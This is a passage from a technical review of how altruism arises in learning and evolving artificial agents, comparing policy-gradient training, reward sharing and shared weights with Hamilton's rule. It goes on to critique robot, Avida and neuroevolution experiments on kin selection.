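The benefit b enters the direction of learning if the sampled actions are correlated. Suppose a programmer gives both copies the same random number in a fraction β of their games and separate numbers in the rest. When the copies have the same number and the same p, they take the same action. The regression slope is then β, and the direction of learning is βb − c.

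With β = 1/2 and p = 1/2, an agent that gives has a giving partner three quarters of the time and averages a payoff of 1.25. An agent that does not give has a giving partner one quarter of the time and averages 0.75, so training increases giving. With β = 1/4, an agent that gives averages 0.875 and one that does not averages 1.125, so training reduces giving. Training increases giving when β exceeds c/b, which is one third here, the same threshold as for relatedness.

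Neither copy influences the other in this example. Allen, Nowak and Wilson objected that the regression form of Hamilton's rule does not distinguish correlation from causation, and the policy-gradient update doesn't either. This is normally harmless because each action is sampled with a fresh random number, as in a randomised experiment, so any reward correlated with the action was caused by it. When the copies share the random number, their actions are correlated, and the update credits each copy's cooperation with reward that the other copy's cooperation caused. This biases training toward cooperation.

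A common signal is not enough to stand in for relatedness, even if it makes the agents behave alike. If both copies see the same coin flip and give with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, a giver's partner gives 82% of the time and a non-giver's partner 18%. That is a slope of 0.64, far above the threshold. Yet training lowers giving after both heads and tails, because the two actions are independent given the coin's result and the update works separately for each result. So β has to be measured over games in which the agent had the same information, and the fact that two trained agents usually act alike is little evidence of its value. Bell and colleagues make a similar distinction for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor tracks the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way that escapes prediction, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task.

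### Rewards that count the partner

A designer can also put the benefit into the reward. If training adds w times the partner's payoff to an agent's own, giving the partner b at a cost of c changes the agent's reward by wb − c, so learning favors giving when wb > c. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) derives this condition with w set to the similarity between artificial genotypes, and notes that it has the form of Hamilton's rule. A team reward, which gives every agent the sum of all payoffs, is the case w = 1, where learning favors giving when b > c.

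Designers sometimes let agents trade shares of their rewards instead. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With two players, w is (1 − s)/s. If b = 3 and c = 1, giving increases the giver's reward after the split as long as each agent keeps less than three quarters of its own reward. Keeping half is equivalent to a team reward.

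When giving raises an agent's training reward under such a scheme, it is not altruism in the sense used here, even though it lowers the agent's payoff in the game. A finding that agents give when wb > c mostly confirms that the learning algorithm works.

Correlated actions and reward weights can also combine. The direction is then

(w + β)b − (1 + wβ)c

With w and β both at 0.2, neither alone reaches the threshold of one third, but together they yield 0.4 × 3 − 1.04 = +0.16, so the agents learn to give. An experimenter who sets w and assumes β is zero would then see the agents give even though wb is less than c.

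A reward weight w can also be negative, sometimes by accident. Subtracting an average reward before each update is harmless if the average comes from earlier games, since a constant does not covary with the action. If the program instead subtracts the average over the N agents currently playing, a gift raises both the partner's payoff and the average. Apart from a positive factor, the result is the same as setting w to −1/(N − 1), which is also the relatedness between random members of a population of N. The effect matters only when N is small. With two agents, w is −1, and each learns to increase its own reward minus its partner's.

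### The set-ups compared

The last row of the table adds evolutionary search over weights for comparison. If a rare mutation makes networks more generous and a share r of the mutants' partners carry it too, the sign of rb − c gives the direction of selection, as it does for genes.

| Training set-up | In place of r | Direction of learning | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, own rewards | 0 | −c | −1 |
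| Shared weights, own rewards, separate random numbers | 0 | −c | −1 |
| Shared weights, own rewards, same random number in half the games | β = 1/2 | βb − c | +0.5 |
| Own reward plus half the partner's | w = 1/2 | wb − c | +0.5 |
| Team reward | 1 | b − c | +2 |
| Shared weights, each reward credited to both players' actions | 1 | b − c | +2 |
| Own reward minus the partner's | −1 | −b − c | −4 |
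| Evolutionary search, half of partners carry the same mutation | r = 1/2 | rb − c | +0.5 |

Whether agents learn altruism depends on which rewards the training program credits to which actions. Shared weights do not produce altruism by themselves, since they appear in three rows of the table with three different outcomes.

### Shared weights in larger games

The most direct evidence on this point comes from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine games in which individual and group interests conflict. Two of the games involve fairly literal giving. In one, a token triples when an agent gives it away, and each token is worth 1 to whoever consumes it, so a gift has b = 3 and c = 1. In the other, a blue mushroom yields nothing to the agent that eats it and 3 units to be divided among the others. It also immobilises the eater for twice as long as a red mushroom, whose reward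 the eater keeps.

Guo and colleagues trained agents on these games with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, and report "essentially identical convergence behavior" with and without shared weights. Changing the reward had a much larger effect. Among agents with shared weights, a common reward typically led to higher group returns than individual rewards did. These results match the derivation's prediction, but the comparison of shared and separate weights relies on the shape of the training curves, and the games are long enough for agents to react to one another.

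The experiment in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) fits less well. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a grid, all controlled by a single value-based network, and had each agent repeatedly play its four neighbours. The payoffs amount to a donation game with c = D and b = 1 + D, where D ranged from 0.10 to 0.40. Cooperation stayed high when the agents explored little and fell steadily as they explored more, most of all where D was large. Weng and Lee also divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation was then so much lower that they set the threshold for collapse at 15%, compared with 55% for the single network.

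Agents cooperated more when they all shared one network than when there were ten, at least when exploration was low. This does not contradict the one-shot derivation, because these agents saw their neighbours' last moves and learned from future rewards as well as immediate ones, so an agent could gain from giving by changing what its neighbours did next.

Correlated actions might also have contributed to cooperation. The threshold c/b was only 0.09 to 0.29, so a modest correlation beyond what the agents' observations explain would have been enough. Exploration would weaken the correlation by adding independent randomness to every action, and in the grouped version only about one neighbour in ten ran the same network. Weng and Lee did not measure the correlation. They favour another explanation for the collapse of cooperation, that a single network cannot distinguish cooperating from defecting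 when it learns from hundreds of exploring agents at once. The estimated values of the two actions moved closer together as exploration rose, which supports this explanation. Cooperation also held up much better when the network received the level of exploration and the stage of training as inputs. That intervention is good evidence for their account of the collapse, but it doesn't explain why the agents cooperated in the first place.

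### Benefits that come back later

Repeated play gives b another way into the update, through who the next partner is. Russell and colleagues studied a rule under which two agents stay together only if both have just cooperated, and otherwise the agent that is learning gets a new partner at random. Giving still costs c in the round in which it happens. But an agent that gives keeps its generous partners and loses many of its stingy ones, so its next partner is more likely to give. Over two rounds the direction of learning is

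b Var(p) − 2c

where Var(p) is the variance, across the population, of the agents' probabilities of giving. The opposite rule, under which a pair stays together only if both defected, works exactly as well over two rounds, because it leaves an agent that did not give stuck with a partner who probably won't give either.

Of the cases so far without heredity, this one most resembles kin selection, because it depends on lasting differences between agents. If all agents give equally often, the variance is zero and choosing partners has no effect. The variance is at most 1/4, which occurs when half the population always gives and the other half never does. Even then, the expression is positive only if b > 8c, a stricter condition than the b > 4c that Russell and colleagues state. The benefit of 3 in the running example would fall well short. Longer episodes relax the requirement, because a good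 partnership then brings benefits over more rounds. A population that starts with enough variance becomes more cooperative, but Russell and colleagues proved that on average it stops short of full cooperation.

Memory can have a similar effect without any change of partner. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes value-based learners that start by always defecting and learn Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Learners that account for how a partner will learn can also end up cooperating. The table applies only to single games between agents that cannot respond to each other.

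### How close learning comes to selection

The resemblance between the two derivations is no accident, and game theorists have known about it for decades. The standard model of selection among strategies is the replicator equation,

dp/dt = p(u − ū)

where p is the share of a strategy in a population, u its payoff and ū the average payoff. In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a simple learning rule leads to the same equation. Under this rule, due to Cross, an agent that has taken an action and received a payoff between 0 and 1 raises the probability of that action in proportion to the payoff, and lowers the others to match. The average change is exactly what the replicator equation prescribes. As *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) puts the result, the agent's whole path converges to the path of the replicator equation as the size of the learning steps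 goes to zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents it as part of a general correspondence between evolutionary dynamics and learning in small steps, and *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) notes several other reinforcement schemes that lead to the same equation.

Hamilton's rule does not carry over to learning unchanged, because the population in learning consists of one agent's competing tendencies to give and not to give. The partner's tendencies form a second population, and each game pairs one random draw from each. Relatedness between the draws is zero, so the replicator equation for the donation game reduces to −cp(1 − p). This equation corresponds exactly to the learning dynamics, and it predicts defection.

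Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, make the same connection for policy gradients. If each member of a population always plays one fixed action, picking a member at random is equivalent to sampling from a single agent that plays each action with probability equal to the share of members who play it. They credit this equivalence to a 2015 survey by Bloembergen and colleagues. They then show that the policy-gradient update has the same form as the replicator equation, so each learner resembles an evolving population of agents that do not learn.

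The match is incomplete because the replicator expression gives the change in the agent's weights, not in its probabilities. The change in p has a second factor of p(1 − p), which makes learning very slow when p is close to 0 or 1. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) makes the same observation about plain gradient ascent and notes that natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, recovers the replicator equation. According to Bouteiller and colleagues, the neural replicator dynamics algorithm of Hennes and colleagues (2020) also avoids the slowdown.

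Someone who stops training early could easily mistake slow unlearning for stable cooperation. In a donation game with c = 1, an agent that gives 99% of the time takes 4.6 units of time to fall to 50% under the replicator equation, but 108 under the plain policy gradient with the same step size. Bouteiller and colleagues saw this slowdown in simulations of 200,000 agents playing rock-paper-scissors, where many agents got stuck playing the same move almost every time.

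Neuroevolution can also approximate gradient ascent. If mutations are small, a mutant's score differs from its parent's by roughly the mutation times the slope of the score. Weighting mutants by their scores therefore moves the average weights up the slope, with some noise. The approximation gets worse with large mutations, with mixing of two parents' weights, or when only a few top scorers reproduce. Even when the approximation is good, the slope depends on who the partners are. In the donation game, the slope with respect to the probability of donating is b − c if each mutant plays copies of itself and −c if it plays the unmutated network. When b > c, selection therefore increases donation in the first case and reduces it in the second.

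### Assumptions that come with genes

Reasoning about genes assumes a population in which some individuals have the trait and others lack it, but agents with shared weights do not vary in this way. When every agent runs the same network, q and p are both 1, so the formula r = (q − p) / (1 − p) gives 0/0 and relatedness is undefined. However, β is still defined as long as the agents choose their actions with some randomness.

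Gradient training also changes a single lineage in place, whereas genetic evolution works through replication and death, as Bouteiller and colleagues stress. This difference favours cooperation in one respect, because rewards, unlike the extra young in Taylor's model, do not compete for places. The programmer can make rewards compete, for example by subtracting the average reward of the current players.

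Natural selection and policy gradients also differ in what they credit. A gene for helping spreads through its effects on all its carriers, including the help they receive from one another, while a policy gradient credits individual actions. An agent surrounded by helpful copies of itself earns a high reward whether or not it helps them, so this reward does not reinforce helping.

Finally, a designer chooses the reward and can set w above 1. Relatedness cannot exceed 1, which is why Hamilton ruled out one-for-one transfers of fitness. With w = 2, b = 0.6 and c = 1, the direction of learning is +0.2, so agents learn to give even though every gift reduces the total payoff. Hamilton's rule therefore puts no limit on the giving that a designer can train through rewards.

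Hybrid methods such as population-based training bring some of these assumptions back, because they also copy the most successful agents. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) evolved the reward as well. Each agent learned from a reward computed by a second network, and all five players in an episode shared the same reward network. Evolution selected policies by each agent's own return but reward networks by the group's total return. Relatedness was complete for the reward network, so selection favoured any reward that raised the group's total. The designers no longer set the reward for a helpful act, but they still chose the group's total as the criterion for copying reward networks.

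## Evolved robots and digital organisms with controlled relatedness

An experimenter who breeds agents by copying whole networks can set r, b and c before the first generation begins. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller bred simulated robots that could either keep the food they collected or give it away, and they set relatedness and the cost of giving independently. Their experiment is probably still the most direct test of the rule on artificial agents.

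### Robots that could keep or share

The simulation modelled Alice, a real two-wheeled robot measuring 2 × 2 × 4 cm. The square arena was 50 cm across and contained eight robots and eight food items. A robot had to find an item, position itself behind it and push it to a target zone along the one white wall. The robots used infrared sensors to detect food and distinguish it from other robots, and two light sensors to locate the wall.

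A small neural network turned the six sensor readings into three outputs. Two set the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the reward for an item it had delivered. The genome consisted of 33 genes, one for each of the network's weights. The weights started at random values, so the first robots moved aimlessly and shared the reward for about half of the items they delivered.

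A robot that kept an item scored c points. If it shared the item, it scored nothing and each of the other seven robots scored b/7. After ten one-minute trials, a robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its points. Waibel and colleagues call this total "inclusive fitness", which is misleading because it counts only the points the robot ended up with and has no term for relatedness. If they had added r times the points given to others, selection would have followed Hamilton's rule by construction.

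Each generation had 200 groups, or 1,600 robots. The researchers drew genomes from the whole population, flipped each bit with a probability of 0.005 (about 1.3 changes per genome), occasionally crossed two genomes, and formed new groups. They repeated this for 500 generations.

### Relatedness by cloning

Relatedness depended on how many members of a group were clones. Each group's founders came at random from the whole population, so two different founders were no more alike than average and had a relatedness of zero. Clones had a relatedness of 1. Relatedness within a group is therefore the share of its 28 pairs that are identical:

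| Robots with each genome | Identical pairs | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Eight different genomes | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 0.25 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 15 | 0.54 |
| 7 and 1 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 28 | 1 |

Strictly, the calculation should subtract the chance that two robots from anywhere in the population are clones, but with 200 groups this lowers 0.75 only to 0.7492.

In a group of seven clones and one outsider, each clone has six copies of itself among its seven partners, while the outsider has none. The robots cannot tell which position they are in, so a genome cannot share items in one position and keep them in the other, and selection acts on the average across positions. Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5. Copies of the sharer's genome then receive an average of 0.75 points from each shared item, for a net gain of 0.25. In a group with three clones of one genome, three of another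 and two of a third, they receive an average of 0.25 points, for a net loss of 0.25.

### When sharing evolved

Waibel and colleagues combined the five values of relatedness with five ratios of c to b. The lowest ratio was 0.01, and the other four matched the positive values of relatedness, counting 0.54 as 0.5. They ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations.

At the lowest cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b), robots shared nearly everything when relatedness (r) was 0.25 or more and almost nothing when it was zero. At the higher ratios, altruism also stayed low until r exceeded c/b. Robots still shared a little below this threshold and kept a little above it, which Waibel and colleagues attribute to mutation. The proportion shared came closer to 0 or 1 the further r was from c/b.

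Where r equalled c/b, neither behaviour should leave more copies than the other, so the level of sharing should drift. The average stayed close to its starting value of 0.5, but the populations diverged. The variance between them, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.204, compared with 0.018 where r was above c/b and 0.015 where it was below.

According to the paper's abstract, Hamilton's rule "always accurately predicts" the minimum relatedness that altruism needs. Altruism was on the predicted side in every treatment, but the treatments were so far apart that any threshold between about 0.75 and 1.33 times c/b would have correctly sorted those where r and c/b differed. The evidence for the exact threshold comes from the four treatments where r and c/b matched, and these were not very precise. With a variance of 0.204, the average of 20 populations has a standard error of about 0.05, so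 a true average of 0.45 or 0.55 could easily have gone unnoticed. In one of the four, r was actually 0.54 and c/b was 0.5, so selection should have slightly favoured sharing, but the test did not detect this.

### Genes that affect driving and sharing

With these payoffs and groups, the condition rb > c follows from Price's equation. The derivation doesn't show whether evolution produces the predicted outcome when the genes are weights in a neural network, where a single change may alter both how a robot drives and how much it shares. To examine how complex the genetics were, Waibel and colleagues took 4,000 robots from the last generation of each of two treatments. They changed one gene in each robot by 32, on a scale from 0 to 255, and ran 100 trials to measure the effects.

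| Effect of a single mutation | r = 0.25, c/b = 0.75 | r = 0.75, c/b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging changed by more than 25% | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| Sharing changed by more than 25% | 13.8% | 45.2% |
| Effect depended on another gene | 59.3% | 58.4% |

In the first treatment, the mutation significantly changed how much 140 robots shared, and 54 of these also foraged differently. In the second, it changed sharing in 432 robots, 189 of which also foraged differently. So about two fifths of the mutations that affected altruism also affected foraging. The percentages in the paper's text, 1.36% and 4.91%, are much lower because they are shares of all the mutants tested.

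Large mutations pose little threat to the rule, because its derivation never assumed small ones. Genes with two effects are a more serious problem, because the derivation did assume that everything else affecting a robot's score was unrelated to sharing. A mutation that makes a robot both more generous and better at foraging can spread even when rb is less than c. Altruism still evolved where the rule predicted, which is the experiment's most useful result for anyone who breeds neural networks. Presumably, enough mutations arose over 500 generations that changed one behaviour without the other.

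### What the robots could not do

A robot always gained c by keeping an item and gave away b by sharing it, whatever the other robots did. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* calls this property equal gains from switching, and none of its examples with this property violate the rule. The experiment therefore tested the rule under conditions where even its critics expect it to work, and did not resolve the dispute over additivity.

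Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits were additive. They argue that interactions between genes within one robot are conceptually similar to interactions between the behaviours of two robots. But synergy between robots would have made the payoff from sharing depend on how common sharing was, and the interactions between genes did not.

A harder test, which nobody seems to have published, would add synergy. In the earlier game with b = 3, c = 1, a bonus of 0.5 for mutual help and r = 1/4, helping spreads only once more than a third of the population helps. Robots with random weights share about half their food. If a similar bonus applied to them, altruism should evolve from a random start even though r is below c/b, while robots first bred to be selfish should stay selfish.

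The robots also had no way to choose whom they helped. They looked identical, started in random positions and had no memory, and any gift went to all seven partners equally. They shared food within the group but competed with the whole population for places in the next generation. This removed the competition among relatives that cancels the benefit of helping in Taylor's model. New groups formed every generation, so population viscosity had no effect.

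Martin Nowak, whose criticism of inclusive fitness started the 2010 dispute, objected more broadly that the study "tells us nothing" about whether the rule makes correct predictions for real organisms, according to MIT Technology Review. His objection reasonably limits what the experiment shows about biology, but it does not affect the result for artificial agents.

Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, is more positive and treats the team's robots as an abstract model of social animals in general. Winfield's account mixes the 2011 test with a 2009 experiment, in which robots in groups of ten could push small tokens alone or heavy ones together. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens for their own benefit, and related robots cooperated on the heavy ones. The task involved synergy, because pushing a heavy token alone achieves nothing,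 but the experiment compared related with unrelated groups and did not locate a threshold.

### Programs that choose whom to help

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) studied agents that could choose which others to help. They used Avida, a software world in which the organisms are small computer programs that copy their own code. Each organism had 100 instructions and occupied one of 3,600 cells on a grid. Organisms that had finished copying exchanged sections of code in pairs, and their offspring went into a parent's cell or a neighbouring one, overwriting any occupant. Organisms with more energy ran their code faster and so made copies sooner, with no separate score for reproduction.

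The researchers added instructions that donated energy to one of an organism's eight neighbours. Each donation took 5 units from the giver and gave the recipient 50, and an organism could make at most 100 donations. The first organisms had none of these instructions, which entered the code by mutation. The instructions differed only in who could receive the energy, so natural selection could favour some ways of choosing recipients over others.

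Donating to a random neighbour did worse than an instruction with no effect, even though offspring stayed close to their parents and neighbours were often relatives. Competition between relatives for cells could explain this. Donating only to parents and offspring did very well, and the organisms evolved to make nearly the maximum number of donations.

Clune and colleagues then added an instruction that donated only to neighbours whose code differed by fewer than 15 edits. It largely displaced donation to kin. Each organism used the similarity instruction about 90 times and the kin instruction fewer than 10 times. Kin were a less reliable target because about 35% of donations to them had gone to organisms that differed by more than 15 edits. Similarity was useful only because the population varied enough. At lower mutation rates, organisms in general became more alike and the similarity instruction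 was less competitive, which fits the definition of relatedness as similarity above the average.

#### A greenbeard that lost

The next instruction made an organism donate only to neighbours that had the same instruction and had used it at least once. This is a greenbeard with perfect detection, so the researchers expected it to win, but it lost to donation based on similarity.

A single donation was enough to qualify an organism for help from every other greenbeard. In a population where everyone donates twice, an organism that donates once receives more than it gives, so selection reduced giving to the minimum. Clune and colleagues tested this explanation by requiring 1, 25, 50 or 100 donations to qualify. In each case, donations rose to about the required number and stopped there. When 100 donations were required, the greenbeard instruction beat both kin and similarity donation.

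Donating to kin didn't need a threshold. Clune and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which an organism mutates to give less than its relatives. At first it outcompetes and replaces them, but only close relatives treat it as kin. Once they are gone, it receives help only from organisms that also give less, and it loses to more distant families whose members still help one another. A similar process can protect a mutant that gives more, although the mutant needs some luck to survive the first few generations.

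In a final version, organisms donated only to others that donated exactly as often as they did, so each level of donation acted as a separate green-beard marker. This instruction also beat kin and similarity donation, and giving remained high for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients differed by an average of about 53 edits, compared with 14 for kin donation. Altruism therefore persisted between organisms with mostly different code because they donated equally often. The instruction also worked when offspring went to random cells, which rules out clustering as the cause.

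These results depend on the software providing perfect recognition. Avida ran each new organism in a separate test environment to check whether it used its greenbeard instruction, so an organism could not display the beard and give nothing. The donation counts also overstate generosity somewhat, because they measure attempts to give rather than energy transferred. An organism with no suitable neighbour was still counted as donating, though it lost no energy.

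The experiment supports the theory's prediction that, among ways of directing help, selection favours the one that best finds other copies of the helping trait. It does not test the threshold in Hamilton's rule. Clune and colleagues report that the outcomes were much the same as long as the benefit was at least about three times the cost. For help between parents and offspring, with relatedness of about one half, the simple rule would require a benefit of only twice the cost. Competition for cells might explain the difference, but the costs and benefits were in energy, and it is unclear how evenly energy translated into offspring.

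### Relatives under other names

Waibel and colleagues created relatives on purpose, but Kay, Keller (also an author of the robot study) and Lehmann argue in *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery* (2020) that many modellers do so without noticing. They took the first 100 Google Scholar results for "evolution of cooperation" and for "evolution of altruism", which gave 195 papers after removing duplicates. Of these, 119 contained a formal evolutionary model, and altruism evolved in 89 of those models for at least some settings. The modellers credited relatedness in 46 of the 89 papers and something else, such as "network reciprocity" or "social diversity", in the other 43. In 17 of those 43, they explicitly denied that relatedness played a role.

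In all 43, according to Kay and colleagues, the agents reproduced and interacted locally, so partners tended to be relatives. One example is a 2009 physics paper by Szolnoki and colleagues, in which players on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. A player then tries to impose its strategy on a neighbour and is more likely to succeed if its payoff was higher. In biological terms, when it succeeds, the neighbour dies and a clone of the player takes its place. After a few rounds, neighbours are often parent and offspring, or siblings, even though the model has no explicit births or deaths.

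The same argument covers agents that imitate one another, including some real robots, because copying a strategy transmits it just as reproduction does. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms in which robots send their network weights to nearby robots and so learn while they work. It cites earlier work in which robots reduced their own chance of survival to help others with whom they exchanged information. Many swarm designers instead give every robot the same controller, which makes relatedness 1, and select for the performance of the whole swarm.

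Kay and colleagues define altruism by its effect on lifetime reproduction, and class any act that eventually gives the helper a net benefit as cooperation. By the general version of Hamilton's rule, a trait with positive benefit (b) and cost (c) can spread only if relatedness (r) is also positive, whatever the model. This makes it less surprising that they found relatedness in all 43 models. The survey's main contribution is to identify how the models produced relatedness, so that experimenters know what to change. For example, if altruism on a network comes from local copying, it should weaken when copies are placed at random.

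Kay and colleagues also worked qualitatively, reading each model's rules to judge whether partners would be related and whether helping would be costly, without calculating r, b and c. This can show that relatedness was present, but not how much altruism it should have produced. Taylor's model has plenty of relatedness but no altruism, and Kay and colleagues agree that competition among kin can prevent altruism from evolving even when partners are related.

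They are sceptical of greenbeards, which they consider unlikely to produce altruism independently of kin selection. One reason is that such systems tend to be unstable unless the signal and the altruism are almost perfectly associated. The Avida results are consistent with this, because the beard colours worked in software that guaranteed such an association.

In other simulations, the modellers build in the result that appears to emerge. *A Study of the Coevolution of Digital Organisms* models male wild turkeys that team up with a relative to compete for mates. The modellers set the benefit of each partnership at one extra relative, and solitary males died out within a few generations. Because they chose this benefit themselves, the simulation illustrates Hamilton's rule but does not test it.

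### Benefits that level off

A more informative extension, *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (Hermsen, 2022), assumes neither additive benefits nor predefined groups. Organisms move at random, reproduce asexually and invest some fraction of their reproduction in helping their neighbours. An investment of 0.05 lowers an organism's reproduction rate by 5%. The benefit to the neighbours levels off as help accumulates, so one more helper adds less where there are already many. Organisms that never help can still survive.

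With suitable settings, a population that began with no altruism evolved it. The organisms formed colonies arranged in a roughly hexagonal pattern. Within each colony, organisms that helped less reproduced faster, and the colony eventually collapsed. But colonies with more altruists lasted longer and split in two more often, so they replaced colonies that died out. Hermsen attributes the final level of altruism to the balance between these two processes.

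Altruism evolved only under conditions that let colonies form, which required organisms to move little and to compete over clearly longer distances than they helped. In the main simulations, the range of competition was four times the range of help. This agrees with the general result that helping must be more local than competition, and it shows that altruism can evolve without additive benefits. The results do not show whether rb > c, with b and c fixed in advance, would have predicted where altruism began. Hermsen explained the outcome by separating selection within colonies from selection between them. Relatedness resulted from how the organisms moved and bred, as it does in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), where the agents are neural networks.

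## Food sharing in a simulated population with no set fitness function

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Max Taylor-Davies, Gautier Hamon, Timothé Boulet and Clément Moulin-Frier (2024) studied whether simulated agents would evolve to give food to their own young. The agents lived on a grid, reproduced when they had enough energy and died when they ran out. They were not scored, whereas the robots in the experiment that tested Hamilton's threshold passed on their genomes in proportion to the points they earned.

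*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) contrasts evolution that has no set fitness function with the usual kind, which divides time into generations so that all agents compete over the same period. Under a minimal criterion, any agent that passes a threshold can reproduce, so the experimenters never have to reset the simulation.

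### Plants, adults and infants

The grid has 100 × 100 tiles and starts with 2,000 agents with random weights, out of a maximum of 2,500. At every step, each tile without a plant has a 0.3% chance of growing one, and a plant provides 20 units of energy. An agent loses 0.1 units per step, plus 1 for any action other than idling. It can store up to 200 units and dies if its energy falls below zero. An agent with at least 85 units can use 30 to produce an offspring if the population is below its limit. The offspring appears beside its parent with 65 units of energy and a copy of the parent's weights, slightly altered by random noise. Agents do not learn, because their weights never change during their lives.

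For its first 100 steps, an agent is an infant and cannot reproduce. An infant that acted at every step would starve after about 59 steps unless it ate. An agent sees the plants and other agents in an 11 × 11 window around it, and two markers show which of those agents are infants and which are its own offspring. At each step, the network selects one action from moving forward, turning left or right, eating, reproducing, idling and feeding, which transfers 20 units to the agent directly in front.

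The recipient gains exactly as much energy as the feeder gives away. But 20 units may save a starving infant, while an adult that already has 200 could not have stored them.

### Making infancy harder

Offspring are nearly copies of their parents, so relatedness is about 1 and Hamilton's rule reduces to b > c. Taylor-Davies and colleagues could not set b directly, so they made infancy harder by lowering one of three things at a time: the energy infants got from food, the chance that an attempt to eat succeeded, or the chance that an attempt to move succeeded. At a setting of one half, a plant gave an infant 10 units of energy instead of 20. The researchers kept the rules for adults the same and expected the changes to raise b without affecting c.

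The simulation first ran for 100,000 steps with feeding switched off. The harder settings generally lowered infant survival, though not smoothly. With feeding switched on, 20 populations then ran at each setting for 500,000 steps, and measurements covered the last 50,000.

The estimate of b was the percentage by which fed infants outlived unfed ones. The amount of feeding was the number of successful feeds divided by the average population. Selectivity was the share of feeds that went from parent to offspring, minus the share of encounters in which an agent faced its own offspring. If 60% of feeds went to offspring and agents faced their own offspring in 40% of encounters, selectivity would be 0.2. Without the subtraction, parents would look selective merely because infants that could hardly move stayed in front of them.

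The table shows how much of the variation between runs each straight-line fit explained.

| Difficulty varied | Log amount, from benefit | Log selectivity, from benefit | Amount, from selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from food | 31.2% | 13.8% | 80.6% |
| Success at eating | 13.8% | 4.3% | 84.8% |
| Success at moving | 29.7% | 24.7% | 86.2% |
| All runs combined | 25.4% | 11.7% | 70.8% |

All the relationships were positive and statistically significant. But benefit explained only about a quarter of the variation in log amount, so populations with similar benefits often evolved different amounts of feeding. The result for selectivity is weaker still, and it has a technical problem because selectivity is a difference that can be zero or negative, and such values have no logarithm. The paper does not explain what happened to runs with those values.

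The amount of feeding and its selectivity are much more strongly correlated. This may be partly because, in a population that rarely feeds, most feeds are probably stray actions that reach offspring no more often than chance. Adding parental feeding then raises both measures. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the extra food went mainly to offspring, but it does not show why. Selectivity may also have increased the amount of feeding. In a mathematical analysis in *Kin discriminating partner choice promotes the evolution of helping* (2025), the ability to choose partners raises the overall level of helping, including when individuals use it to favour kin.

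### Problems in measuring b, c and r

The benefit estimate compares infants that received food with infants that did not, but the two groups can differ in other ways. A parent in a patch full of plants has more food to give, and its infant also has more to eat. Timing also biases the estimate, because an infant that lives longer has more chances to receive a meal. Suppose meals don't help infants survive, half of the infants die at step 60 and the rest survive infancy, and each has a 1% chance of a meal at every step. About 58% of the infants that got a meal would survive, compared with 40% of the others. This bias disappears when every infant survives, so it could produce some of the rise in estimated benefit as infancy gets harder.

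More feeding could also raise the estimated benefit directly, even if each meal is worth the same, because an infant fed ten times counts the same as one fed once. Giving food to randomly chosen newborns and counting their later offspring would avoid all these problems.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues did not measure c, and it probably did not stay fixed. Each meal uses 20 of the 30 units of energy the parent needs for another birth. If the parent would have spent that energy on reproduction, it gives up two thirds of a newborn per meal, and a newborn is worth less when fewer infants survive. That loss equals 0.4 of an adult offspring when 60% of infants survive unaided, but only 0.1 when 15% do. Making infancy harder therefore lowers c as well as raising b.

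The same calculation gives a testable threshold. If a fraction s of infants survive without help, a meal can raise an infant's chance of survival by at most 1 − s. This can exceed the cost of 2s/3 only if s is below 0.6. The real threshold would be higher, because a parent cannot turn the food into births when it is at its energy ceiling or the population is at its limit. The researchers recorded infant survival without feeding but did not compare it with a predicted threshold.

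Relatedness between parent and offspring never varied. The paper puts it at 1 − σ, or 0.98, where σ is the standard deviation of the mutation noise. Strictly, if the noise is independent of the parent's weights, the regression slope of offspring on parent stays at 1 and the effect of the noise belongs in the second term of Price's equation, but the difference is too small to matter. With a single value of r and no measured c, the experiment cannot be used to find the point where rb = c, which was the aim of the robot experiment. It supports the rule's direction, since agents fed others more where feeding was worth more. Taylor-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller quantitative test would need a continuous measure of relatedness.

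### Scattering the newborns

To learn how food reached the agents' own offspring, Taylor-Davies and colleagues reran the simulations in two ways. In one, they removed the marker for an agent's own offspring but kept the one for infants. In the other, they placed newborns at random on the grid. Both changes weakened the relationships between benefit and how much and how selectively agents shared food, but random placement weakened them considerably more. The researchers concluded that population viscosity mattered more than kin recognition.

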